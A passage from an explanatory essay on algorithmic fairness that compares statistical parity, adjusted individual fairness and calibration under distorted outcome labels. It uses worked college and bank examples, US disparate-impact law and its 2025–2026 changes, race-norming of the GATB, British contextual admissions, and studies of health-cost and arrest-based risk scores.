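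The people who lose out may also include some who suffered the same injustice. Suppose 15 of B's 60 upper-band applicants overcame the disadvantage of an underfunded school. The college now turns away a third of B's upper band, so if it draws lots, it will reject about five of those 15.

A defender of parity can answer that some injustices affect a whole group. Teachers may expect less of A's children even in good schools, and then all 80 lower-band applicants have a claim. Parity also helps when the college does not know which schools its applicants attended. But if the injustice lies in the schools and the college does know, it can give extra credit to everyone from an underfunded school, in either group. That would direct help more closely to the applicants who were harmed, though it might leave a decision gap.

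### Unfair ways to satisfy parity

Parity determines how many people from each group get the favourable decision, but not which people. Dwork and colleagues give three examples of the unfairness this allows.

An organization can satisfy statistical parity and still choose the wrong people by mistake. In one example, the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the most talented go into finance. An organization that seeks talent by selecting people with a background in economics will overlook the minority's best candidates, even if it selects from both groups at the same rate. A group-blind rule would not prevent this, because the mistake comes from ignoring group membership. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* likewise warns that imposing parity on a predictor that has too little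 information can lead to unfair treatment.

In another, an institution deliberately chooses unqualified people, like the employer who wants an excuse to turn the minority away later. The college could fill all of A's 40 places from the lower band. It would reject Ines, and A's students would graduate at half the rate of B's. The next year, the college could cite those results as a reason to admit fewer applicants from A. Dwork and colleagues describe a milder form in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but check less carefully that firms invite the strongest ones.

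In the last example, parity holds for a whole group but not for its parts. An advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups, but picks people likely to want it from one group and people unlikely to want it from the other. A lender could use this method to avoid group A by showing a loan offer to half of A and half of B, choosing people from B who need a loan and people from A who do not. Nearly all the borrowers would then come from B.

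These examples show that parity is not enough for fairness, but Dwork and colleagues also show how a lender could drive away most of a minority when parity is not required. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes a minority of 100. Ninety members of the minority and 90 other people have poor credit, and a lender shows all 180 a less attractive loan offer than it shows everyone else. A lender who dislikes the minority could replace the less attractive offer with a hostile message, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Either way, the lender would treat people with similar credit similarly.

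Their compromise tries to prevent both kinds of abuse. It matches members of one group to members of the other, as similar as parity allows, and treats each person like their match. In the college example, A's upper-band applicants are matched to upper-band applicants from B. Half of A's lower band must also be matched to B's upper band, and because A's lower-band applicants are all alike, each has a 50% chance of such a match. If B's upper-band applicants have a 67% chance of admission, Ines has the same chance as Jakob, and A's lower-band applicants have a 33% chance. Each group gets 40 places, and the college expects about 53 graduates.

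The college can no longer favour A's weakest applicants over Ines. But the compromise relies on the similarity metric, so it cannot correct an organization's mistakes about which members of a group are talented.

### A decision gap as evidence in law

United States employment law takes unequal selection rates into account but does not require parity. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, which lawyers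 call disparate-impact liability.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for identifying suspicious gaps in selection rates, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer may be liable if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Hertweck and colleagues describe this as statistical parity with some leeway. An employer with the college's figures would fail, because 20% is only a third of 60%. To pass, it would have to choose at least 36 people from A and at most 44 from B.

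Failing does not settle the matter, however. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice, such as a test, causes the gap.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
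3. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

If the employer's test predicts success in the job as well as the college's test predicts graduation, that is good evidence that the test is related to the job. The applicants could not win by proposing 40 jobs for each group, since the employer would then expect fewer successful workers. They would do better to propose references that reveal overlooked talent, like the teachers' reports that let the college admit 35 people from A and 45 from B without losing graduates. That alternative still falls just short of the four-fifths rule, because 35 is 78% of 45, but under the law an alternative only has to reduce the gap without sacrificing anything the employer legitimately needs.

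Employers may nevertheless treat the rule as a target. Hertweck and colleagues cite research by Raghavan and others, who found that vendors of algorithmic hiring tools treat it as a strict requirement. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The firefighters' complaint resembled Jakob's, since they lost promotions they had earned under the announced test.

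### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, issued on June 9, 2026, would make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. It presumes that tests and similar requirements are related to the job, and employers need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Applicants would have to prove that their alternative works equally well, including on cost. An employer could therefore defeat the proposal to use references by raising a reasonable doubt about whether they are worth the expense.

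The opinion also treats a gap only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, whereas under *Griggs* a gap can be evidence of an unnecessary barrier, whatever the employer intended. Former leaders of the federal agencies that enforce these laws disagree with the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long found Title VII's rules compatible with each other, and that the opinion relies too heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

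Other parts of the government have gone further. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal funds. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The change closest to the college example came in July. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department would no longer count a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discrimination unless the discrimination was intentional. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's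 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The four-fifths rule may also lose its official basis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, final action is planned for November 2026, and the change is planned to take effect in January 2027, though other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

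Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII, and Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into that law in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep checking their selection rates. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate-impact case on its way to the Supreme Court could affect employment law itself.

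## Individual fairness with features adjusted for group disadvantage

Adjusted individual fairness, unlike statistical parity, starts from the applicants' own records. It corrects these records for group disadvantage and then requires that people with similar corrected records be treated similarly.

### Adding points and comparing ranks

The simplest correction adds points to a disadvantaged group's test scores. Binns imagines a college that concludes that adversity lowers group A applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college then treats an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from B with 1600. Dwork and colleagues noted in 2011 that some admissions offices already added points for students from disadvantaged groups.

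Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, turned this idea into a general measure. They shift the disadvantaged group's merit scores by a constant so that both groups have the same average. They then pair people from different groups who have similar scores after the shift and check whether a model makes similar predictions for both people in each pair.

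A college can also compare applicants by their rank within their own group. The top tenth of A then counts as similar to the top tenth of B, whatever their marks. This can give different results from adding points to A's marks. Suppose B's marks are spread evenly from 50 to 90 and A's from 40 to 60. Adding 20 points to A's marks makes the averages equal and raises A's best applicant from 60 to 80, but a quarter of B still scores higher. If the college compares ranks, A's best applicant counts as equal to B's best.

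### Roemer's rule

The usual reason for correcting records is the luck egalitarian view that comparisons between people should reflect only what they are responsible for. Binns gives the example of two people with the same exam mark, one of whom took the exam in a second language. That person has probably shown more ability or made more effort, and a fair metric could take this into account.

Effort is hard to separate from circumstances, however, because circumstances affect how hard people try. In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist John Roemer (2002) addresses this problem by dividing a population into types, each made up of people in the same circumstances, such as children whose parents belong to the same economic class. If one type generally makes less effort than another, Roemer attributes the difference to their circumstances and holds nobody responsible for it. He therefore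 measures each person's effort by its rank within their type.

Suppose that effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type, but is higher than only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer concludes that a person with this effort tried very hard if they belong to the disadvantaged type, but not if they belong to the advantaged one. A fair policy should, as far as possible, give equally good results to people at the same rank within their types. People who try harder than others of their type may still do better. Heidari and colleagues adapted this rule into a fairness criterion for machine learning.

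Institutions can rarely observe effort directly, so Roemer infers it from results. If a policy treats everyone in a type alike and more effort always leads to a better result, the person with the tenth-best result in a type also made the tenth-greatest effort. A college could then measure applicants' effort by their test ranks within their type.

This shortcut treats everything else that varies within a type, including talent and luck, as effort. Roemer admits that nobody lists all the relevant circumstances, and calls the assumption politically conservative because it compensates disadvantaged people too little. For example, Omar skipped a preparatory course to help pay the family's rent. Unless the college counts family income as a circumstance, it will treat Omar's lower mark as a lack of effort.

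*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) praises Roemer for not trying to split a person's qualifications into effort and circumstance, but warns that the rule creates an "apples and oranges problem". An institution with limited places eventually has to compare people of different types, and equal ranks may not represent equal effort. David Jenkins similarly objects that Roemer's model wrongly assumes we can compare effort between people in radically unequal circumstances.

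Comparing ranks also assumes that no group chose to work harder than another, because every group has the same share of people at each rank. A college that compares ranks has therefore accepted, at least for admissions, the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

### Correcting the college's records

Suppose the invented college's upper band starts at 60 marks, and 40 of A's 80 lower-band applicants scored between 50 and 59. The college decides that poor schooling lowered the marks of A's applicants by 10, and adds 10 to each of their results. The upper band now contains 60 applicants from A and 60 from B. Taking the top 60 from each group would select the same people.

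The college now regards these 120 applicants as alike and has 80 places for them, so it draws lots. Each applicant has a 67% chance of admission, and on average 40 from each group get in. The college achieves statistical parity, on average, without reserving places for either group.

But changing the records does not change anyone's chance of graduating. If marks within a band don't help predict who will graduate, the 40 applicants who moved up still have a 0.4 chance. In A, the corrected upper band would produce 20 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 32 graduates out of 60, or 53%. In B, it would produce 48 out of 60, or 80%. A single score for the band would be about 0.67, which is 13 points too high for A and 13 points too low for B, so the scores would no longer be equally calibrated.

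Whether this is an objection depends on what the correction was for. Suppose instead that A's applicants took the test in a second language, and that 80% of the 40 who moved up would graduate. The corrected scores would be equally calibrated. The raw scores would not be, because 60% of A's original lower band would graduate, compared with 40% of B's. Correcting a misleading test can therefore improve calibration, but correcting for poor schooling makes it worse if the schooling reduced people's chances of graduating.

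Binns groups both cases under "unjust structures", but adjusted individual fairness conflicts with equal calibration only in the second. Even then, the college could use the corrected marks to choose students and the calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to decide who needs extra teaching.

### When similar treatment guarantees parity

Dwork and colleagues proved that a decision rule that treats similar people similarly cannot produce a gap in decisions between two groups larger than the earthmover distance between them. This is why correcting the records produced parity.

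This follows from pairing each member of A with a different member of B, which is possible because the groups are the same size. Similar treatment means that two partners' chances of a favourable decision differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by at most the average distance between partners. This holds for every pairing, so the gap is at most the smallest average distance, which is the earthmover distance. When no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that treats similar people similarly reaches this limit, so only a small earthmover distance guarantees a small gap for every such rule.

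With the bands at distance 1, moving 20 of A's applicants into the upper band reduces the college's earthmover distance from 0.4 to 0.2. Moving 40 reduces it to 0, and every such rule then produces parity, even if the college prefers the lower band.

Dwork and colleagues suggested using the theorem in reverse to find a metric that makes the earthmover distance small while staying as close as possible to the original. They would mainly change the distances between members of different groups, so that one of the strongest applicants from A counts as more similar to one of the strongest from B than to someone from B with the same mark. Adding 10 marks to everyone in A fits this approach because it leaves the differences in marks within each group unchanged. Dwork and colleagues did not say how to measure how close two metrics are.

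*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* examines how to achieve parity while changing a model's predictions as little as possible. It finds that the best method treats people similarly if they have similar standing within their own groups. It also proves, under mild assumptions, that this method violates a strict form of unadjusted individual fairness unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. These results support Binns's pairing, because achieving parity with the least loss of accuracy amounts to comparing people by rank within their groups.

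### Who gains and who is better qualified

Parity alone would let the college give all of A's places to the group's weakest applicants. A corrected metric makes this much harder because the weakest applicants from A count as similar to the weakest from B, so the college could not favour them without favouring their counterparts in B.

The correction may still help the wrong people, because a group's average disadvantage may be a poor guide to what any one member has faced. Suppose again that 20 of A's 80 lower-band applicants went to good schools. If they were just below the upper band, the extra marks would give them half of the 40 new positions in it. The 15 upper-band applicants from B who went to underfunded schools receive no extra marks, and their chance of a place falls from 100% to 67%.

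Jakob, an upper-band applicant from B, may now lose a place to Lena, whom the correction moved up from A's lower band. Binns acknowledges a similar problem in the bank example. Whether the bank uses parity or an adjusted metric, a man may object that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman, a complaint that individual fairness was supposed to prevent.

The college can answer that Jakob is not better qualified than Lena, but it has to explain what it means by "qualified". If it means that the test understates Lena's ability, Jakob can ask for evidence, such as graduation rates for earlier students like Lena. At the invented college, that evidence would support Jakob. If the college means that Lena achieved as much as anyone could expect from a pupil at a bad school, lower graduation rates do not prove it wrong. But Jakob can then ask why a college should award places for overcoming disadvantage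 instead of for being likely to graduate. The college needs a separate argument to answer him, because an adjusted metric already assumes an answer.

### The size of the correction

The college also has to defend its choice of 10 marks. The table shows what would happen if a smaller or larger correction moved a different number of A's applicants into the upper band. In each case, the college draws lots among everyone in the corrected band.

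| Applicants from A moved up | Places for A | Places for B | Graduation rate of corrected upper band, A | Graduation rate of corrected upper band, B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 80% | 80% | 64 |
| 20 | 32 | 48 | 60% | 80% | 58 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 53% | 80% | 53 |
| 60 | 46 | 34 | 50% | 80% | 50 |

The applicants' records don't show which row is right. The college would need to know how A's applicants would have done with better schooling, and people who disagree about the causes of the gap will estimate this differently. Binns suggests that in some contexts the most workable assumption is that disadvantage explains the whole gap. A college that compares ranks is already making that assumption, so it doesn't have to estimate the effect of disadvantage, but it will overcorrect if part of the gap has another cause.

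### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, made the best-known attempt to compare people by rank within their group. It used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to choose which job-seekers to refer to employers. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. According to Linda Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a critical account from 1994, officials feared that this gap would deter employers from using the test.

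In the early 1980s, the service therefore began converting each applicant's raw score into a percentile within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic and other). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and any other applicant at the 38th. The service referred applicants in order of percentile and did not tell employers each applicant's group.

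The Justice Department called the practice reverse discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two departments agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. In its 1989 report, which includes the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the committee favoured keeping some form of adjustment. It estimated that referring the top fifth of majority applicants by raw score would mean referring only about 4% of minority applicants. Using percentiles would raise this to 20%, while the correlation between scores and job performance would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test somewhat overpredicted Black workers' performance, as some studies suggested, the correlation would fall further, from 0.23 to 0.18.

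The committee could not argue that the test understated how well Black applicants would perform, because the evidence pointed slightly the other way. It argued instead that the test predicted performance poorly for everyone, and that its mistakes kept more able people out of work in groups with lower average scores. One of its examples was a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already employed. Gottfredson later simulated what an adjustment would do to the same figures:

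| | White | Black, raw scores | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| People who pass and are good workers | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |

The adjustment gives good Black carpenters about the same chance of passing as good white ones, but it makes a pass much weaker evidence that a Black carpenter is good at the job. The sample is small and the pass mark was arbitrary, so the percentages are only illustrative. They show the same problem as the invented college, where 53% of A students and 80% of B students in the corrected band graduate.

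The committee recognised this problem. It warned that employers who saw only percentiles might assume that two people with the same percentile had the same raw score, or would do the job equally well. It also proposed an alternative that answers the question of how large a correction should be. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the correlation between scores and job performance, the simplest version adds

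(1 − r²) × m

to each minority applicant's score. A perfect test would need no correction. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula adds 91% of the gap, which is almost the same as using percentiles. The formula makes the size of the correction depend on evidence about the test, but only for people who accept that able workers in every group should have the same chance of referral.

Gottfredson objected that the adjustment raised the score of every Black and Hispanic applicant and nobody else, although the test's mistakes harmed low scorers of every race. Because the service referred the highest scorers first, the main beneficiaries were minority applicants who had already done well, not the low scorers whom the test had wrongly rejected. *Civil Rights* (1991), an article in Reason magazine, criticized the system for treating race alone as the cause of the gap and ignoring poor education and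 limited opportunities. By then, Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole had decided to suspend the test altogether.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting test scores by race, sex or ethnicity. Gottfredson reports that the ban had support from both parties and almost no opposition. Its sponsors were trying to show that the act was not a "quota bill", and the public saw the adjustments as racial preferences.

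### Contextual admissions in the United States and Britain

The 1991 ban covers employment tests, not college admissions. But in 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not use race as they had in admissions. An American college can no longer give an applicant extra points for belonging to a racial group. It may still consider the applicant's account of how race has affected their life, as well as family income and school quality.

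Even these corrections have become riskier. In 2025, the Justice Department warned federally funded institutions against using criteria such as geography as a substitute for race. The same year, the College Board, which runs the SAT, withdrew Landscape, a tool that gave admissions officers information about applicants' schools and neighbourhoods.

British universities correct for disadvantage more openly, through contextual admissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Be clear on contextual admissions policy, universities told*, this can mean lower entry requirements, a guaranteed interview or a closer look at an application. Advancing Access' *Contextual Admissions Key updates for supporting your students* describes the University of Liverpool's policy, which lowers entry requirements by up to two grades. Applicants can qualify if they have been in care or live in an area that is deprived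 or sends few people to university.

These criteria are closer to Roemer's types than racial categories are, but a family's circumstances can still differ from the average for its area, so a wealthy family in a poor neighbourhood may qualify and a poor family in a wealthy one may not.

These policies address large gaps in university entry. The Sutton Trust's *Advancing Social Mobility* (2026) reports that pupils in England eligible for free school meals are about 20 percentage points less likely than others to enter higher education by age 19, and that this gap has not narrowed in two decades. Fewer than 5% of eligible pupils attend the universities with the highest entry requirements, compared with about 14% of other pupils.

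In July 2026, Universities UK, which represents the sector, published national guidance on contextual admissions. *Contextual Admissions* (2026) presents them as a way "to take account of structural inequality" and says universities must not use them to fill places. But Naomi Abayasekara, who led the project, also describes them as a way to understand an applicant's "potential to succeed". The invented college had to choose between these two justifications. Students admitted with lower grades should do about as well as their classmates if those grades conceal potential, but they may not if the aim is to make up for unequal schooling.

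In *Universities* (2026), a ministerial reply to a parliamentary question, Josh MacAlister says that universities make their own admissions decisions but must admit students who are likely to succeed. Universities UK believes there is good evidence that contextual admissions can widen access without lowering academic standards, and points to Scotland, where the share of students from deprived areas has grown.

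Fryer, Deeks and colleagues (2026), in *UUK Contextual Admissions Guidance*, welcome the guidance but point out that nobody really knows how universities design their policies. They worry that some universities may base how far they lower their entry requirements on how many students they need to recruit. In November 2026, TASO, which evaluates efforts to widen access to higher education, announced that it would help six institutions work out what their policies are meant to achieve and how.

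Universities will need to decide what a grade reduction is for before they can judge whether it works. Fryer and colleagues imagine a university where students admitted with a two-grade reduction are slightly more likely to drop out in their first year. If the university lowered its entry grades to find hidden potential, it might conclude that it had lowered them too far. If it wanted to make up for unequal schooling, it might accept the higher drop-out rate or spend more on helping those students to stay.

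## When the recorded outcome is itself distorted

Auditors test equal calibration by comparing scores with recorded outcomes, so errors in the records can make an unfair score look fair. In Binns's bank example, the clerks' leniency towards men makes the files wrong. The other injustice in the example, that single mothers face unpredictable bills, doesn't affect the files' accuracy.

Accurate files can also reflect injustice. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out, in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. The missed payments are real, and an accurate file would include them.

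### A bank that is stricter with women

A hypothetical bank has 100 male and 100 female customers. Its loan terms allow a ten-day grace period after each due date, but clerks apply it only to men and mark women late from the first day. In each group, 60 people usually pay before the due date, 20 usually pay during the grace period, and 20 often pay later. The people who usually pay during the grace period therefore have good files if they are men and poor files if they are women.

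The table shows what happens with everyone's next loan, where "on time" means within the ten days.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good files | 80 | 60 |
| Recorded as repaying on time | 72 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Actually repaid on time | 72 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Poor files | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded as repaying on time | 8 (40%) | 16 (40%) |
| Actually repaid on time | 8 (40%) | 26 (65%) |
| Everyone, recorded rate | 80% | 70% |
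| Everyone, actual rate | 80% | 80% |

The bank gives people with good files a score of 0.9 and people with poor files a score of 0.4, without using sex. An auditor who checks these scores against the bank's records will find they meet even the stronger version of equal calibration. Yet the score is 25 points too low for women with poor files, and the 10-point gap in the records does not exist in reality.

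More records of the same kind would not help. Let T = 1 mean that a person actually repaid on time. Let m be the share of on-time repayments that clerks mark as late, among people with a given score and sex. If clerks never make the opposite mistake, then

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = P(T = 1 | S = s, G = g) × (1 − m).

For women with poor files, m is 10/26, so the recorded repayment rate is 0.65 × 16/26 = 0.40. The auditor sees only this rate, which would be the same if clerks made no mistakes and these women really repaid 40% of the time.

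Checking error rates would not help either, because they are also calculated from the clerks' records. Statistical parity can be checked without those records, since it only compares the shares of men and women who get loans. If the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 0.8, it lends to 80% of men and 60% of women. But an auditor would see the same gap if the records were accurate, so the gap does not show that they are distorted.

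### Comparing people by the same files

Nora and Tom both usually pay five days late, but Tom has a good file and Nora has a poor one. Karl also has a poor file, because he often pays weeks late. A metric based on the uncorrected files puts Nora at distance 0 from Karl and at a greater distance from Tom. Unadjusted individual fairness therefore allows the bank to favour Tom over Nora and requires it to treat her exactly like Karl.

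The clerks' mistake makes both measures fail, and the same correction fixes both, which supports Binns's pairing. If the bank goes back to the payment dates and gives everyone the ten days, 80 men and 80 women have good files. In each group, 90% of people with good files and 40% of people with poor ones actually repay on time. Nora and Tom now have the same score, and the scores are equally calibrated to what people really did.

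### Health costs as a measure of need

This problem has affected patients across the United States, where hospitals use commercial algorithms to select those with complex needs for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had unusually full access to one of them, including its inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted.

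The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, and the hospital treated this as a prediction of need. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. Care for patients with the median score cost $5,147 on average if they were Black and $4,995 if they were white. For patients in the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

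But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, jobs, childcare and distrust of doctors may have kept some people from getting care.

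They estimated the effect of correcting this in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, each with a different target:

| Target | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
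|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The retrained algorithms are a better guide than the simulation to what a hospital could achieve, because the simulation used patients' later health, which nobody knows when choosing patients. Changing the target from cost to illness still nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen.

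Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with the same scores.

Comparing individual patients could have exposed the problem if the metric were based on chronic conditions. Two equally sick patients would then count as similar, and their scores would be too far apart. If the metric also included past spending, the same patients could count as different, and the gap could seem justified. Unadjusted individual fairness can therefore reveal a distortion that equal calibration misses, as long as the records used to compare people don't share it.

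### After the hospital study

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* later used the case as its example of a biased target. It tells reviewers to ask whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs.

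In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They kept cost as the target but removed past spending and demographics from the inputs, cutting the number of features from 150 to 128. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

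Adding information can do harm when the recorded outcome is distorted, even though it is often the right way to improve coarse scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that including a feature in a simple model worsens predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is positively correlated with the recorded outcome but negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse.

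Their main example is a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again, yet may be more likely to be rearrested. Including neighbourhood in a tool would then make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

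### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts' risk scores usually predict arrests rather than crimes, and the difference is hard to measure because nobody has a full record of crime. Speeding is an exception, since phones can record how fast people drive. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to be cited for speeding than white drivers travelling at the same speed.

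The Becker Friedman Institute cautions that this may not hold for other drivers or other states. It also notes that car insurance usually costs more after a citation. An insurer could predict citations perfectly and still overestimate how much minority drivers speed.

For other crimes, researchers have to estimate what the police miss. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, start from a simple formula:

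crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate.

If police make an arrest for one in ten offences in one group and one in twenty in another, two arrests represent about 20 offences in the first group and 40 in the second. Zilka and colleagues estimated real arrest rates from national surveys. In these surveys, Black men who reported using drugs, selling drugs or driving under the influence were more likely than white men who did to have been arrested for it. They then added simulated undetected crimes to arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and calculated the scores that 10,000 people would receive from four risk tools now in use.

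Among people of the same sex and age band with similar arrest records, Black people scored only 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people, with each tool's full range set to 100 points. When people were matched on the partly simulated crime records instead, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points. The comparison by arrest records is in effect a test of unadjusted individual fairness, and the tools come close to passing it because the test and the tools use the same arrests.

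The size of the larger gap is uncertain because the estimate relies on simulated crimes and applies national arrest rates to one county. But the gap persisted when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, possibly because the survey of crime victims had too little data on them.

Arrest records can also understate Black offenders' share of violent offenses. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

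Much of this difference came from where the crimes happened. Simple assaults led to an arrest 26% of the time in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the time in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A tool trained on rearrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis.

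A court could not correct its scores by subtracting points from every Black defendant, because drug arrests may exaggerate Black people's offending relative to white people's, while assault arrests may understate it. Police records alone can't show whether they do, because victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Fogliato and colleagues add that past arrests, which the tools use as inputs, have the same defects as future ones.

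### Better targets, better files or parity

To see what each remedy can do, suppose the hypothetical bank makes 140 loans and draws lots when too many people have equal claims. The figures are averages.

| Policy | Loans to men | Loans to women | Loans to the 20 wrongly marked women | Loans repaid on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing files and target | 80 | 60 | 0 | 126 |
| Existing files, corrected target | 80 | 60 | 0 | 126 |
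| Existing files, statistical parity | 70 | 70 | 5 | 123.5 |
| Corrected files and target | 70 | 70 | 17.5 | 126 |

If the bank corrects only the target, it checks the payment dates on new loans but still judges applicants by their old files. Equal calibration then becomes a useful test again. Among people with poor files, 65% of women and 40% of men repay on time, so no single score can be accurate for both groups, and the auditor can detect the problem. But women with poor files still rank below everyone with a good file, and the bank still can't distinguish Nora from Karl. The hospital achieved more by changing its target because its claims data included diagnoses, which helped distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

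If the bank corrected only the files, 80 women would have good files, but clerks would record only 62 of them (78%) as repaying on time, compared with 90% of the men. An auditor who trusted those records would conclude that the bank was overrating women, and might advise it to undo the correction.

Statistical parity gives women the right number of loans, but many go to the wrong women. It moves ten loans from men with good files to women with poor ones, and on average only five go to women like Nora. Adding points to every woman's file has a similar weakness, since it would help women who really paid late as much as those the clerks wronged. Either policy may still be the best the bank can do if it has lost the payment dates.

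Parity in selection rates can also make matters worse. Black patients made up 12% of the hospital's sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off for automatic referral. Someone who checked only selection rates might have thought the algorithm favoured them. Equal rates would have reduced their share of places, although they needed a larger share because they were sicker on average.

### When the record is right and the cause is unjust

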